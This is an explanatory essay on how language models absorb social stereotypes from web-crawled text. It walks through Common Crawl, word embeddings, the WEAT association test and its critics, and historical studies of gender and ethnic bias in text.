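# Stereotypes learned from web text: neutral reflection of language or harm in use

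## How a language model learns associations from web text

Turkish uses one pronoun, *o*, for both "he" and "she", so "O bir doktor. O bir hemşire." doesn't specify whether the doctor and the nurse are men or women. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan reported in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (2016) that Google Translate translated this as "He is a doctor. She is a nurse."

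English needs a pronoun here, and the software chose one based on a stereotype, which is an association between a social group and a trait, role or value, whether or not any statistic supports it. An association is a statistical tie between words that a system has learned from text, much of it from the web. Software that handles language learns enormous numbers of these ties, because most of what it learns about the meanings of words comes from them. Whether the resulting stereotypes are a neutral record of how people write or a wrong to the people described depends partly on how the learning works.

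### Common Crawl and its route into models

Common Crawl is a nonprofit that has maintained a free public archive of web pages since 2008. Gil Elbaz founded it in 2007 to give researchers web-wide data that otherwise only a search company could gather. According to Common Crawl, he still chairs the board, his family's foundation is the main funder, and about 18 people work there. The archive now exceeds 10 petabytes and grows by roughly one crawl a month. The latest crawl holds 2.20 billion pages from 41.2 million hosts (Common Crawl, *November 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*, 2026). Each release includes the raw pages and files of plain text extracted from them.

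Baack (2024) points out in *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich*, a study for the Mozilla Foundation, that Common Crawl's archive is neither the whole web nor a representative sample of it. Common Crawl also deliberately leaves hate speech in the archive because some of its users study it. Developers therefore train language models on filtered versions. Google built an early one, C4, from a single crawl in 2019; RefinedWeb and FineWeb are later examples.

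*Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's report on a language model with openly documented training data, describes one such route in unusual detail. The developers began with 252.6 billion documents from 104 crawls made between mid-2013 and late 2024, and this pool supplied most of the model's pre-training text. They then filtered by web address, cut lines with too many digits or with shop-page phrases such as "items in cart", and dropped pages that an automatic classifier did not recognise as English. Baack finds that the filters behind popular versions of the archive are simple and often aimed at pornography and menu text. Filters of this kind would not remove a clear, well-spelled sentence about a nurse and her patients.

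Frontier models are still trained on text from Common Crawl. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which also covers later releases in that model's line, lists Common Crawl text as part of a corpus of more than 10 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 also names Common Crawl among its public sources. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* is less specific, and its description of pre-training data mentions "publicly-available web-documents" without naming a dataset.

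None of this amounts to publishing the data. AIAL, a research group that grades these summaries, found in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) that most developers name Common Crawl without giving the version, and that none lists the websites it crawled. The group's running tally, *GPAI Training Transparency*, now counts 80 summaries and 46 models that appear to need one but lack it. Companies have become less open in general. The average score on the 100-point scale of *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) fell from 58 to 40 in a year, and training data was among the most opaque subjects.

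Anyone can download the trained parameters of an "open-weight" model, but *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) cautions that releasing a model's weights does not mean releasing its training data. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) audited the documentation of 41 model releases and found that none of the 27 open-weight entries gave enough detail for an outsider to reconstruct the training data. Meta named the data sources for its first Llama model and gave the share of each, but did not do this for later versions. Showing that a model only mirrors the stereotypes in its training text requires comparing the model with that text, which nobody outside the companies that make the leading commercial systems can do properly for those systems.

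### From counting neighbours to word embeddings

The learning rests on what linguists call the distributional hypothesis, the claim that words occurring in similar contexts have similar meanings. *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models* (Resnik, 2025) traces the theory behind today's systems and cites J. R. Firth's 1957 line, "You shall know a word by the company it keeps". Someone who had never met the word "nurse" could guess a good deal about it after seeing it in a thousand sentences beside "hospital", "ward" and "patient".

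The simplest way to use the idea is to count. Take three words and record how often each of three others turns up close by. The numbers here are invented:

| | "hospital" nearby | "wood" nearby | "she" nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | 6 | 0 | 8 |
| doctor | 12 | 0 | 5 |
| carpenter | 0 | 12 | 1 |

Each row is a vector, a list of numbers that can be pictured as an arrow in space. Words with a similar mix of neighbours have arrows that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how closely two arrows' directions match. It is calculated by multiplying the two rows column by column, adding the results, and dividing by the product of the arrows' lengths.

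cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

For "nurse" and "doctor", the numerator is (6 × 12) + (0 × 0) + (8 × 5) = 112. The lengths are √(36 + 64) = 10 and √(144 + 25) = 13, so the similarity is 112 / 130, or 0.86. For "nurse" and "carpenter", it is 0.07. With counts like these, 0 means no shared neighbours and 1 means the same neighbours in the same proportions. We can therefore tell from the counts alone that nurses and doctors have something in common that carpenters lack.

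But suppose writers had put "she" near "doctor" 16 times instead of 5. The doctor row would become 12, 0, 16, double the nurse row, and the similarity would rise to 1. In this small table, the two jobs differed only in the balance between "hospital" and "she", so changing the pronoun count alone erases the difference.

With a real vocabulary, each word's row would need a column for every word in the language, and most entries would be zero. A word embedding replaces that row with a few hundred numbers, which an algorithm adjusts until words that appear in similar contexts lie close together. This compression saves space and also lets indirect evidence connect words. Resnik gives the example of *Les Misérables* and Thermopylae, which seldom appear in the same passage. Both often appear near "outnumbered", since Victor Hugo's insurgents and the Spartans each faced a far larger army, and that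 shared word is enough to connect them. A job and a group of people can become linked in the same way, even if no sentence states the link.

An embedding compresses the co-occurrence counts from a text rather than simply recording them. Caliskan and colleagues note that this compression substantially strengthens the signal in the raw counts, and that earlier pilot work with the raw counts gave much weaker results.

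Their study used GloVe, a word-embedding method that Pennington, Socher and Manning introduced in 2014. The researchers used ready-made vectors distributed by GloVe's makers, partly to stay close to what real applications used and partly to leave themselves fewer choices. They picked the largest set because they needed vectors for fairly uncommon first names. It was trained on a Common Crawl corpus of 840 billion tokens and represents each of 2.2 million distinct words with 300 numbers. The study, published in *Science* in 2017, showed that these vectors reproduced a range of biases that psychologists had measured in people.

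Directions in such a space carry meaning too. Pairs of words that differ only in gender, such as "man" and "woman", are separated by roughly the same distance and direction. One weakness of GloVe is that it gives each spelling a single vector, whatever its sense. The name "Will" has the same vector as the verb "Will" capitalised at the start of a sentence. Because of this ambiguity, Caliskan and colleagues had to discard the least name-like fifth of their names.

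### Predicting the next word

Today's language models learn by prediction. During pre-training, the long first stage on bulk text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the training procedure compares those probabilities with the token that did. The penalty at each step is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer. Averaged over N tokens, this is the cross-entropy:

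H = −(1/N) × Σ log P(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁)

Training adjusts the model's parameters, often billions of them, to make H as small as possible.

Suppose that in the training text the words "The nurse said that" are followed by "she" nine times in ten and by "he" once. If the model gives each pronoun a probability of one half, the average penalty (in natural logarithms) is 0.69. At 0.9 for "she" and 0.1 for "he" it drops to 0.33, the lowest value possible. At 0.99 and 0.01 it rises to 0.47. The training objective therefore penalises a model for either correcting or exaggerating the stereotype in its data. This is probably the best technical support for the idea that models mirror their data, though it applies only to the model's probabilities and not to how a product uses them.

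Modern models also improve on GloVe, which gives each word a single vector, by computing a new vector for each occurrence from the word and the text that precedes it. "Will" therefore gets one vector in "My brother Will signed the form" and another in "The form is ready. Will she sign it?" In "The nurse adjusted his mask", the pronoun is evidence of this nurse's gender, and a good model uses it. The learned association has the most influence when the sentence doesn't indicate gender, as in the Turkish example.

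That is close to how Resnik defines bias. He compares the probabilities of a system's outputs given a particular input, P(o|a), with their probabilities when one ignores the input, P(o), and sets

B = 1 / D(P(o|a) ‖ P(o))

where D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the first distribution departs from the second. If the input makes no difference at all, D is zero and the bias is infinite. The definition covers any leaning that comes before the case at hand, and by itself implies no blame. Caliskan and colleagues use "bias" in a similarly neutral way and keep the word "prejudice" for biases that people judge unacceptable.

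After pre-training, a language model can continue text but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers address this in a later stage, post-training, which shapes how the model answers. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google lists instruction examples, reinforcement-learning data and human preferences as post-training data. In a widely used method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate or rank sample answers from the model. Developers use these judgements to build a second model that predicts which answers people prefer, then adjust the language model towards answers that score well.

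Developers usually add a term that penalises straying too far from the pre-trained model, because without it training can drift into gibberish that happens to score highly. Resnik argues that the adjustment must therefore preserve most of what pre-training built, and that nobody can see clearly which associations it has altered. He cites a 2024 study by Hofmann and colleagues, in which models described African Americans favourably when asked directly but still showed prejudice against African American dialect. Those models are now old, but the results show that a polite answer is weak evidence about a model's underlying associations.

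### Definitions and social habits

Resnik's central example uses three statements about nurses that are statistically true in the United States. Nurses work in health care, they tend to wear blue on the job, and they will probably wear a dress to a formal event. The first is part of what the word "nurse" means. The second could easily have been otherwise, and nobody minds if a person or a machine relies on it. The third could also have been otherwise, but a party guest who used it to guess who was a nurse, picking women in dresses over men in suits, would give offence, even though the statistics favour that guess.

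In pre-training, a language model learns associations from how often words occur together. "Nurse" occurs near "hospital" far more often than near "theater", and it occurs with "she" or "her" far more often than with "he" or "him". Using either pattern lowers the cross-entropy, and the formula has no term for whether an association reflects a word's definition or a habit of the society that wrote the text.

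This argument has limits. Text contains many male nurses but hardly any nurses who have nothing to do with health care, so a good predictor may well learn that nurses are linked less firmly with women than with health care. Text also contains arguments about sexism, and Resnik grants that a model can describe the difference in words. His argument is stronger for the blue clothing and the dress. Both are loose regularities, and distinguishing them requires a judgement about which inferences are fair to draw about people, which prediction doesn't supply. The computer scientist Sorelle Friedler said in IEEE Spectrum's *AI Learns Gender and Racial Biases From Language* that "we need to decide which of these biases are linguistically useful" and which are a problem for society.

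People who accept this account of how a model learns still disagree about the stereotypes it picks up. On the reflection view, a learned stereotype is neutral because it only reflects what the text contains. Proponents of the harm view argue that it wrongs or disadvantages people when a system acts on it or spreads it.

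## Measuring stereotypes in Common Crawl text

Much of the evidence for these stereotypes goes back to the 2017 study by Caliskan and colleagues, who adapted a psychological test designed for people and ran it on the GloVe vectors.

### The Implicit Association Test

The psychologist Anthony Greenwald and colleagues introduced the Implicit Association Test, or IAT, in 1998. Words appear on a screen one at a time, and the participant sorts each with one of two keys. In one round, flower names and pleasant words share a key, while insect names and unpleasant words share the other. In another round, flowers go with unpleasant words and insects with pleasant ones. Most people sort faster when flowers go with pleasant words. Psychologists take the difference in speed as a sign of how closely a person associates the paired ideas.

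Researchers usually report the result as Cohen's d, the difference between the two average reaction times (on a logarithmic scale) divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. Greenwald's team tested 32 people on flowers and insects and found a d of 1.35. Other versions of the test use social groups. According to *The Science of Implicit Race Bias*, the race version is meant to capture automatic associations of "good" and "bad" with White and Black Americans.

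Bryson (2017) cautions in *We Didn't Prove Prejudice Is True (A Role for Consciousness)* that the IAT compares two whole sets of pairings and cannot isolate any one part, so "people find flowers more pleasant than insects" is not quite an accurate summary of the flower result. Someone who is fond of insects could still show the usual effect if flowers went with pleasant words a little more easily. The version for word vectors has the same limitation.

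### How WEAT works

The Word Embedding Association Test, or WEAT, replaces reaction times with cosine similarity. It needs four lists: two sets of target words, X and Y, which are equal in size, and two sets of attribute words, A and B. Each target word w gets a score for how much closer it lies to A than to B:

s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B

Let A be a list of male words ("he", "man", "brother") and B a list of female ones. X contains "carpenter" and "plumber", and Y contains "nurse" and "librarian". If "carpenter" has an average similarity of 0.40 to the male words and 0.25 to the female words, its score is +0.15. Here is a full set of invented scores:

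| Set | Word | Score |
|---|---|---|
| X | carpenter | +0.15 |
| X | plumber | +0.10 |
| Y | nurse | −0.25 |
| Y | librarian | −0.10 |

The effect size is the gap between the two sets' average scores, divided by the standard deviation of all the scores together:

d = (mean score of X − mean score of Y) / (standard deviation over X and Y)

The averages are 0.125 and −0.175, a difference of 0.30. The standard deviation of the four scores is 0.160, so d is about 1.87.

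The largest possible value of d is 2. If both X words had one score and both Y words had another, every score would be half the gap between the two scores away from the overall average. The standard deviation would then be half the gap, making d equal to 2. Any variation within a set raises the standard deviation and lowers d.

An effect size near 2 can therefore come from very small differences. Dividing all four scores by a hundred leaves d at 1.87. Adding 0.30 to each score also leaves d unchanged, even though all four words then lean male, with "nurse" at +0.05. WEAT can show only that "nurse" and "librarian" are more female than "carpenter" and "plumber" in this set of vectors.

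A permutation test then estimates how often chance would produce a difference this large. Its statistic is the sum of the X scores minus the sum of the Y scores, here 0.25 − (−0.35) = 0.60. If the occupations had nothing to do with gender, any other way of dividing the four words into two pairs should give about as large a difference. The six possible divisions give 0.60, 0.20, 0.10, −0.10, −0.20 and −0.60. Only the actual division reaches 0.60, so the p-value is 1/6, or about 0.17.

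No set of scores could have done better, because one division in six is always the real one. With three words in each set there are 20 divisions, and the p-value can just reach 0.05. With eight there are 12,870, and with 25 about 126 trillion. (The formula in the paper counts only divisions that exceed the observed value, which would make p zero in this example. Its description in words counts ties as well, and 1/6 follows from that reading.)

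### Ten comparisons

Caliskan and colleagues chose IATs that dealt with attitudes across society and used words instead of pictures. They took the word lists from the psychologists' own studies, which kept them from picking words that would give the answer they expected. For two further comparisons, they used first names from a well-known hiring experiment. They also repeated everything on a second set of vectors, made with a different algorithm (word2vec) from a smaller body of text (Google News).

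| Targets | Attributes | People, d | Common Crawl, d | Common Crawl, p | Google News, d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers / insects | Pleasant / unpleasant | 1.35 | 1.50 | 10⁻⁷ | 1.54 |
| Instruments / weapons | Pleasant / unpleasant | 1.66 | 1.53 | 10⁻⁷ | 1.63 |
| European American / African American names | Pleasant / unpleasant | 1.17 | 1.41 | 10⁻⁸ | 0.58 |
| Same, names from hiring experiment | Pleasant / unpleasant | – | 1.50 | 10⁻⁴ | 1.24 |
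| Same, names from hiring experiment | Shorter pleasant / unpleasant lists | – | 1.28 | 10⁻³ | 0.72 |
| Male / female names | Career / family | 0.72 | 1.81 | 10⁻³ | 1.89 |
| Maths / arts | Male / female words | 0.82 | 1.06 | 0.018 | 0.97 |
| Science / arts | Male / female words | 1.47 | 1.24 | 10⁻² | 1.24 |
| Mental / physical illness | Temporary / permanent | 1.01 | 1.38 | 10⁻² | 1.30 |
| Young / old people's names | Pleasant / unpleasant | 1.42 | 1.21 | 10⁻² | −0.08 |

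All ten comparisons on Common Crawl came out in the expected direction. The main figures, including 1.50 for flowers, 1.41 for names, 1.81 for careers and 1.06 for maths, are the same in the 2016 draft and the published paper.

The researchers warn against comparing the columns for people and for vectors, because d depends on how much people's reaction times vary in an IAT and on how much words vary in WEAT. For career and family, d is 1.81 for the vectors and 0.72 for people, but this doesn't mean the vectors are more than twice as sexist as the public. WEAT also has only one "subject", an average over everyone who wrote the text, so it can't show how writers differ. Bryson gives the example of the original IAT study, in which Korean Americans and Japanese Americans each found their own group's names easier to pair with pleasant words. The WEAT researchers could not look for that pattern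 in Common Crawl because they couldn't tell which pages either group had written.

The names result has drawn the most attention, but the size of the effect varied between sets of word vectors. The psychologists' list had 50 names for each group. Many of the African American names were too rare in the corpus to use, so the researchers dropped 18 of them, then dropped 18 European American names at random to match. The effect was 1.41 in the Common Crawl vectors and 0.58 in the Google News vectors, where rare names are even rarer.

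The choice of attribute words also affects the result. The longer "unpleasant" list includes "jail", "poverty" and "murder". News reports about imprisonment or poverty could bring African American names closer to those words even if every reporter wrote with sympathy, because word vectors don't record that sympathy. The shorter list mostly avoids this problem by using words such as "nasty", "awful" and "horrible". With that list, the effect is smaller but still large, at 1.28, so crime and poverty reporting is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

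I put less weight on the illness comparison because the result may reflect little more than how English speakers use the words it tests. Its mental-illness words are "sad", "hopeless", "gloomy", "tearful", "miserable" and "depressed", most of which are ordinary words for passing moods. The "permanent" list includes "chronic", which is commonly used with "illness" and "disease" in medicine.

### Occupations and androgynous names

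WEAT compares vectors with human reactions. To compare them with facts, the researchers devised a variant, the Word Embedding Factual Association Test (WEFAT). It scores one word at a time:

s(w, A, B) = (mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B) / (standard deviation of cos(w, x) over A and B)

It then checks whether these scores predict a measured property of what each word names. The researchers took 50 occupations and the percentage of women in each from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics for 2015. GloVe has vectors only for single words, so they shortened "chemical engineer" to "engineer" and left out jobs they could not shorten this way. The correlation between a job word's female association and the share of women in that job was 0.90. For 50 names that both men and women use, such as Kelly, Jesse and Taylor, the correlation with the 1990 census was 0.84. The researchers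 suggest that the older name data may explain the lower figure.

The occupation result is the best single piece of evidence for the reflection view. An algorithm that only counted words could rank jobs quite accurately by their share of women. But the correlation would still be 0.90 if the vectors had doubled every gender association, so it doesn't show whether they copy the pattern or exaggerate it.

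Accuracy about jobs also does not extend to the rest of the table. For example, there is no census data on how pleasant first names are. Bryson recalls being told, "You realise you just proved prejudices are true", and answers that the study showed only that some biases reflect parts of historical reality. As a counterexample, she cites the strong association of the right hand with good and the left with bad, which persists because it was part of the culture for so long, even though hardly anyone in Europe has believed it for centuries.

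### From the draft to *Science*

The draft appeared in August 2016 under a bolder title, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*. By the time *Science* published the paper, "necessarily" had gone and "human" had become "human-like". Several claims changed in the same direction:

| | 2016 draft | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | "Bias is identical to meaning" | The contexts of words capture "much of what we mean by meaning" |
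| What AI acquires | It "will inevitably inherit human-like prejudices" | It will acquire historic cultural associations, "some of which can be objectionable" |
| How many biases | "the entire spectrum of human biases reflected in language" | A possibility that language reflects all implicit biases, which needs further research |
| Prejudice | A bias that people find unacceptable | An action that someone takes on the basis of a stereotyped bias |
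| Google News check | Every repeated test significant, with a high effect size | One exception, the names of young and old people |

The published version also leaves out a check of translated pronouns for the 50 occupations and most of the draft's argument against "debiasing" vectors. Bryson later called the *Science* version "way better and more accurate" and said the three of them were "slightly mortified" by parts of the draft.

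The strength of the claim people remember, "bias is meaning", depends on how its terms are defined. If "bias" covers any prior leaning and a word's meaning is its pattern of use, the claim follows almost at once. It sounds far more alarming if "bias" has its everyday sense. Princeton CITP's *Language necessarily contains human biases, and so will machines*, the post in which Narayanan announced the draft, invited that everyday reading with its statement that AI would "inevitably imbibe these biases".

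Within days after the draft appeared, Schmidt (2016) argued in *Language is biased. What should engineers do?* that closeness between word vectors, which are compressed word counts, proves nothing about meaning unless one has already decided that the vectors capture meaning. Bryson replied that usage could be a valid definition of meaning, and that search engines have relied on this definition for years. That shows the definition is useful, but I think Schmidt is right that being useful doesn't make it correct. Using "she" more often near "doctor" moves the vector for "doctor", but few English speakers would say it changes what the word means. This objection doesn't refute the published wording, which is that contexts capture *much* of meaning.

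The redefinition of prejudice received less notice but may matter more. In the draft, a set of vectors can itself contain prejudice, but in the version published in *Science*, the vectors contain stereotyped biases, and prejudice begins when somebody acts on them. Under that definition, a reader who holds the reflection view could accept almost all of the published findings.

### Does language explain prejudice?

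In the published paper, Caliskan and colleagues kept one of the draft's contested ideas, a "null hypothesis" about prejudice in people. They argue that one must first show that a prejudiced decision did not come from repeating patterns absorbed with language before giving an explicit or institutional reason for it.

Schmidt objected that this confuses correlation with causation, since a society's prejudice will show up in what its members write whether or not text is the source. He also thought that the draft relied on a very strong form of the idea that language determines thought. The draft linked the results to favouritism towards one's own group, but he could not see how this applied to flowers and insects. He suggested that people identify more with insects, even though they find flowers more pleasant.

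After the study was published, Woudhuysen made a political version of the complaint in *The psychobabble behind the ‘AI is racist’ claim*. He argued that the study separates racism and sexism from their causes in the economy, policy and institutions such as immigration control. In his view, this makes progress seem to depend on better language and updated software, while the structures that hold people back stay in place.

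The researchers addressed this in the draft, writing that they did not necessarily expect the null hypothesis to be true in most cases and wanted to measure how much language alone could explain. The published version omits that sentence, though it now asks only whether language explains "(some of)" the spread of prejudice. Bryson similarly writes that the study showed children could learn prejudice from word patterns, not that they do.

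Even "could" deserves some caution, because a person reading 250 words a minute without sleep would need more than 6,000 years to read GloVe's 840 billion tokens. The occupation data also gives Woudhuysen some support. Hiring, schooling and law did much to determine who became a plumber in 2015, and the pattern in the text could have come from the workforce. The researchers describe the relation between gender stereotypes and gaps at work as complex and possibly "mutually reinforcing". I see no good reason to treat language as the default explanation.

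Woudhuysen also doubts the IAT itself, calling it "incredibly reductionist" and pointing to an early experiment with 17 Korean American students. Sample size is a weak objection, since three of the IATs in the table drew between 28,000 and 43,000 people online. It is harder to say what the test measures. In the draft, Caliskan and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which people's IAT scores did not predict how well they cooperated in a laboratory. In the published version, they leave this study out and instead present their results as adding to the IAT's credibility.

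One can draw nearly the opposite conclusion. GloVe has no attitudes towards anybody, yet it produces the same pattern as people. This fits the suspicion that the IAT measures familiarity with a culture's habits of speech. The title of a 2012 conference paper that Bryson lists as related work states that the IAT "reflects shallow linguistic environment and not deep personal attitudes". If that is right, we learn less about prejudice in people from the GloVe study than its authors hoped, but its findings about web text still hold.

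### Word frequency and the choice of words

Other critics accept WEAT's aim but question how it is calculated. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019) prove in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* that WEAT can indicate an association where the text contains none. This is because WEAT uses cosine similarity, which divides by the lengths of the vectors, and in GloVe and word2vec a vector's length depends partly on how common the word is.

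Suppose a name occurs equally often with one pleasant and one unpleasant word, so its vector has a dot product of 3 with each of theirs. The name's vector has length 2. The pleasant word's vector has length 3 and the unpleasant word's has length 2.5, only because one word is more common than the other. The cosines are then 3/(2 × 3) = 0.50 for the pleasant word and 3/(2 × 2.5) = 0.60 for the unpleasant word, so WEAT would score the name as leaning towards unpleasant.

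Ethayarajh and colleagues accept that this rarely matters for gender, since "man" and "woman" or "boy" and "girl" are about equally common. They worry more about lists such as the pleasant and unpleasant words used in six of the ten comparisons. Long lists should even out some of the differences, but Caliskan and colleagues don't report whether the words in their two lists are equally common overall.

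The second proof shows that with one word in each set, the effect size is always 2 or −2, however small the difference, because there is no variation within the sets. Ethayarajh and colleagues use this to show that the choice of attribute words can reverse the result. "Door" comes out as more male than "curtain" when the attribute words are "masculine" and "feminine", and more female when they are "man" and "woman", both times with a p-value of 0.0.

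That p-value of zero is partly an artefact. Two words can be divided in only two ways, and the p-value is zero only under the formula that ignores ties. Counting the observed division raises it to 0.5. The 2017 study used at least six words in each set because single pairs are noisy, and it took the words from published lists. The example is more of a warning about later studies whose authors write their own word lists.

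Ethayarajh and colleagues propose a replacement that skips the division by length of the attribute words' vectors. It takes the direction that separates pairs such as "man" and "woman", and measures how far a word's vector extends along it. Since the result has a direct interpretation in terms of word counts, they could compare the gender association in a text with the one in vectors trained on it. They did this for word2vec and Wikipedia:

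| Words | Average strength in the text | Average strength in the vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 200 neutral words, such as "ballpark" | 0.125 | 0.119 |
| 68 stereotyped words, such as "nurse" | 0.253 | 0.450 |
| 164 words gendered by definition, such as "queen" | 0.231 | 0.522 |

Neutral words changed little, while stereotyped words became nearly 80% more gendered on average. "Nurse" went from 0.190 in the female direction in the text to 1.047 in the embedding, and "architect" went from leaning slightly female to leaning male. Ethayarajh and colleagues attribute the increase to indirect associations like the one between *Les Misérables* and Thermopylae. Critics of WEAT thus found that it can overstate bias, but also that stereotypes are stronger in the vectors than in the text, which counts against the view that an embedding only reflects the text.

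### The trouble with analogies

Many people first heard of biased embeddings through analogies. To form an analogy, researchers take the vector for "doctor", subtract "man", add "woman", and look for the nearest word. The most famous example, "man is to computer programmer as woman is to homemaker", is in the title of a 2016 paper by Bolukbasi and colleagues, which appeared at about the same time as the WEAT draft.

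In *Fair is Better than Sensational*, Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019) found that the standard code for completing analogies cannot return any word in the question. For "he is to doctor as she is to", it cannot return "doctor", so it returns "nurse". When they removed the restriction, the usual method returned "doctor", and it returned "computer programmer" for the programmer analogy.

The analogies are poor evidence for or against bias in the vectors. When the usual method is allowed to return a word from the question, it tends to do so whatever the subject. It completes "man is to king as woman is to" with "king", for example, and its accuracy on a standard set of analogies falls from 74% to 21%.

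Researchers can also easily select analogies that match what they expect. Nissim and colleagues describe a 2019 paper by Manzini and colleagues that reported "black is to criminal as caucasian is to police". Manzini's team had accidentally reversed the query, but still found an answer that fitted their expectations by looking further down the list of results. These problems don't affect WEAT, which uses no analogies and fixes its word lists in advance. Nissim and colleagues agree that embeddings contain human biases, and they praise the 2017 study for checking its results against real job figures.

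### Association tests on current models

Measuring bias in vectors is useful in practice only if the results correlate with bias in the systems that use them. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020) reports that they do not. It describes how WEAT was first used to show that text contains the patterns found by the IAT, and how researchers later came to treat it as a predictor of biased behaviour "via a somewhat muddy logical journey". *Can We Derive Explicit and Implicit Bias from Corpus?* (2019) adds that WEAT measures open and unconscious bias together. A web crawl contains deliberate insults as well as unthinking habits, and both affect the vectors.

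The context-dependent vectors of today's language models tend to point in a narrow range of directions, so even unrelated words can have a high cosine similarity. *Understanding the Self-Reflection Mechanisms of LLMs through Biased Attitude Associations* (2026) cites several studies that found cosine-based tests unreliable for this reason, and others that first isolate the relevant direction and measure only along it.

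WEAT still works on embedding models, which turn a passage into a single vector. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) applies it to two of them, from the Gemma and Qwen3 families, using 20 job advertisements with assertive, "agentic" language and 20 with cooperative, "communal" language. The agentic advertisements were closer to male words, with effect sizes between 1.01 and 1.45. The researchers call this evidence indirect because they were studying the behaviour of chat models, which are separate from these embedding models.

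Researchers mostly test chat models for stereotypes by prompting them. In the LLM Word Association Test (Bai and colleagues, 2025), the model receives a list of words and two names and must write one of the names after each word. The score is the share of pairings that match the stereotype. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) uses a version of this test to study attitudes to a Dutch street language in seven models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some models did not follow the format, and the researchers discarded any response with fewer than half of the pairings. This kind of test works on commercial systems whose vectors are not public, but it measures the model after post-training, so it can't show how much of the result comes from web text.

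The 2017 word lists remain in use. *RPAM* (2026) introduces a measure of association for language models and tests it on all ten comparisons and on human ratings of how similar or pleasant words are. Its developers say that the measure predicts a model's output well, which critics found WEAT did not do.

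## The argument that models learn the conceptions of the past

Every association that WEAT finds in web text comes from people who wrote before the model existed, and some of them held ideas that many people have since given up. Narayanan described the resulting worry in Princeton University's *Biased bots*. He said that AI systems "may be perpetuating historical patterns of bias" that society might be trying to move away from. Written out in steps, the argument looks like this:

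1. People wrote the training text at some earlier time, and it carries their associations.
2. Training rewards a pattern for being frequent, whether or not society has since rejected it.
3. After release, a model's associations stay fixed while large numbers of people consult it.
4. People can overrule a habit of thought by an explicit decision. A model trained on text alone cannot.
5. The model therefore applies past conceptions to present people.

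Most of these steps appear in the 2016 draft by Caliskan and colleagues or in Bryson's essay about the study, though neither lists them this way.

A "past" conception can be one from an earlier date or one that a society has decided to leave behind. Bryson has the second meaning in mind when she suggests that stereotypes may simply be real regularities "that our society has decided we want to change". A conception that is past in this sense can still be accurate about most people today. Evidence about the age of training text is relevant only to the first meaning.

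### A century of text, decade by decade

Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2017), in *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes*, tested whether text carries the associations of its time. They used nine sets of word vectors, each trained on books and other writing from a single decade of the twentieth century. For each decade, they averaged the vectors of male words into one vector and those of female words into another. They then measured how much further a job word lay from the male average than from the female one:

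bias(w) = ‖w − v(men)‖ − ‖w − v(women)‖

The bars stand for distance, so a negative score means that the word lies closer to the male words.

Garg and colleagues compared these scores with US census figures for the share of women in each job. The two were correlated in every decade from 1910 to 1990, and a given score corresponded to roughly the same share of women throughout. A score of −0.05, for example, corresponded to a workforce that was about 12% female. From the 1950s to the 1990s, the average score moved steadily towards zero as more women entered these jobs.

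The vectors also reflected opinions about jobs. Online workers rated how stereotypically male or female each job was, and the researchers compared these ratings with the scores of modern vectors trained on Google News. The ratings accounted for 66% of the variation in the vectors' scores, while the actual share of women in each job accounted for 41%. When the researchers put both into one regression, only the ratings remained significant. This supports the claim that models learn conceptions, since the vectors followed people's beliefs about a job more closely than the share of women in it.

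Adjectives changed too. These are the three most strongly associated with each group in three of the decades:

| Group | 1910 | 1950 | 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, compared with men | charming, placid, delicate | delicate, sweet, charming | maternal, morbid, artificial |
| Asian surnames, compared with White surnames | irresponsible, envious, barbaric | disorganized, outrageous, pompous | inhibited, passive, dissolute |

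Garg and colleagues warn that the rankings of single words are noisy, and "morbid" is an example. The broader patterns are more reliable. Gender scores for adjectives changed sharply between the 1960s and the 1970s, at the height of the women's movement. Words for intelligence, which had leaned strongly towards men, moved towards women, while words for physical appearance showed no significant trend.

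Some associations grew stronger over time. The word "emotional" became more closely tied to women. In vectors trained on the *New York Times* from 1988 to 2005, the link between Islam and words such as "terror" and "bomb" increased after the 1993 World Trade Center bombing and again after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Newer text can therefore introduce new stereotypes, and a model trained only on this year's writing would still learn many.

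Researchers have also trained language models only on old text, which is an extreme test of the first premise. In *Wieszcz-XIX*, Kocur (2026) trained models on about 3.1 billion words of Polish published between 1800 and 1918, and warns that they reproduce the period's prejudices, including antisemitic statements. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) gives a similar warning about a Classical Chinese model and its sources' views on gender, ethnicity and social rank. These papers show that a model can learn the outlook of a past period from text alone, though neither warning includes a measurement of how often the models reproduce such views.

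### How old web text is

Models trained on the web learn from much more recent writing, though it is hard to date. Common Crawl records when it collected a page, but as *DatedGPT* (2026) points out, a page collected in 2015 may date from the 1990s.

In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) estimated the age of the pages in C4, Google's filtered version of the April 2019 web crawl, by looking up when the Internet Archive had first saved each of a million random addresses. By this measure, 92% of the pages dated from 2011 to 2019, and a smaller but noticeable number were 10 to 20 years old at the time of the crawl. The figure is approximate, because the Internet Archive sometimes saves a page months after it appears and had no record of about a third of C4's addresses, but the past that a model learns from C4 is still mostly the decade before the crawl.

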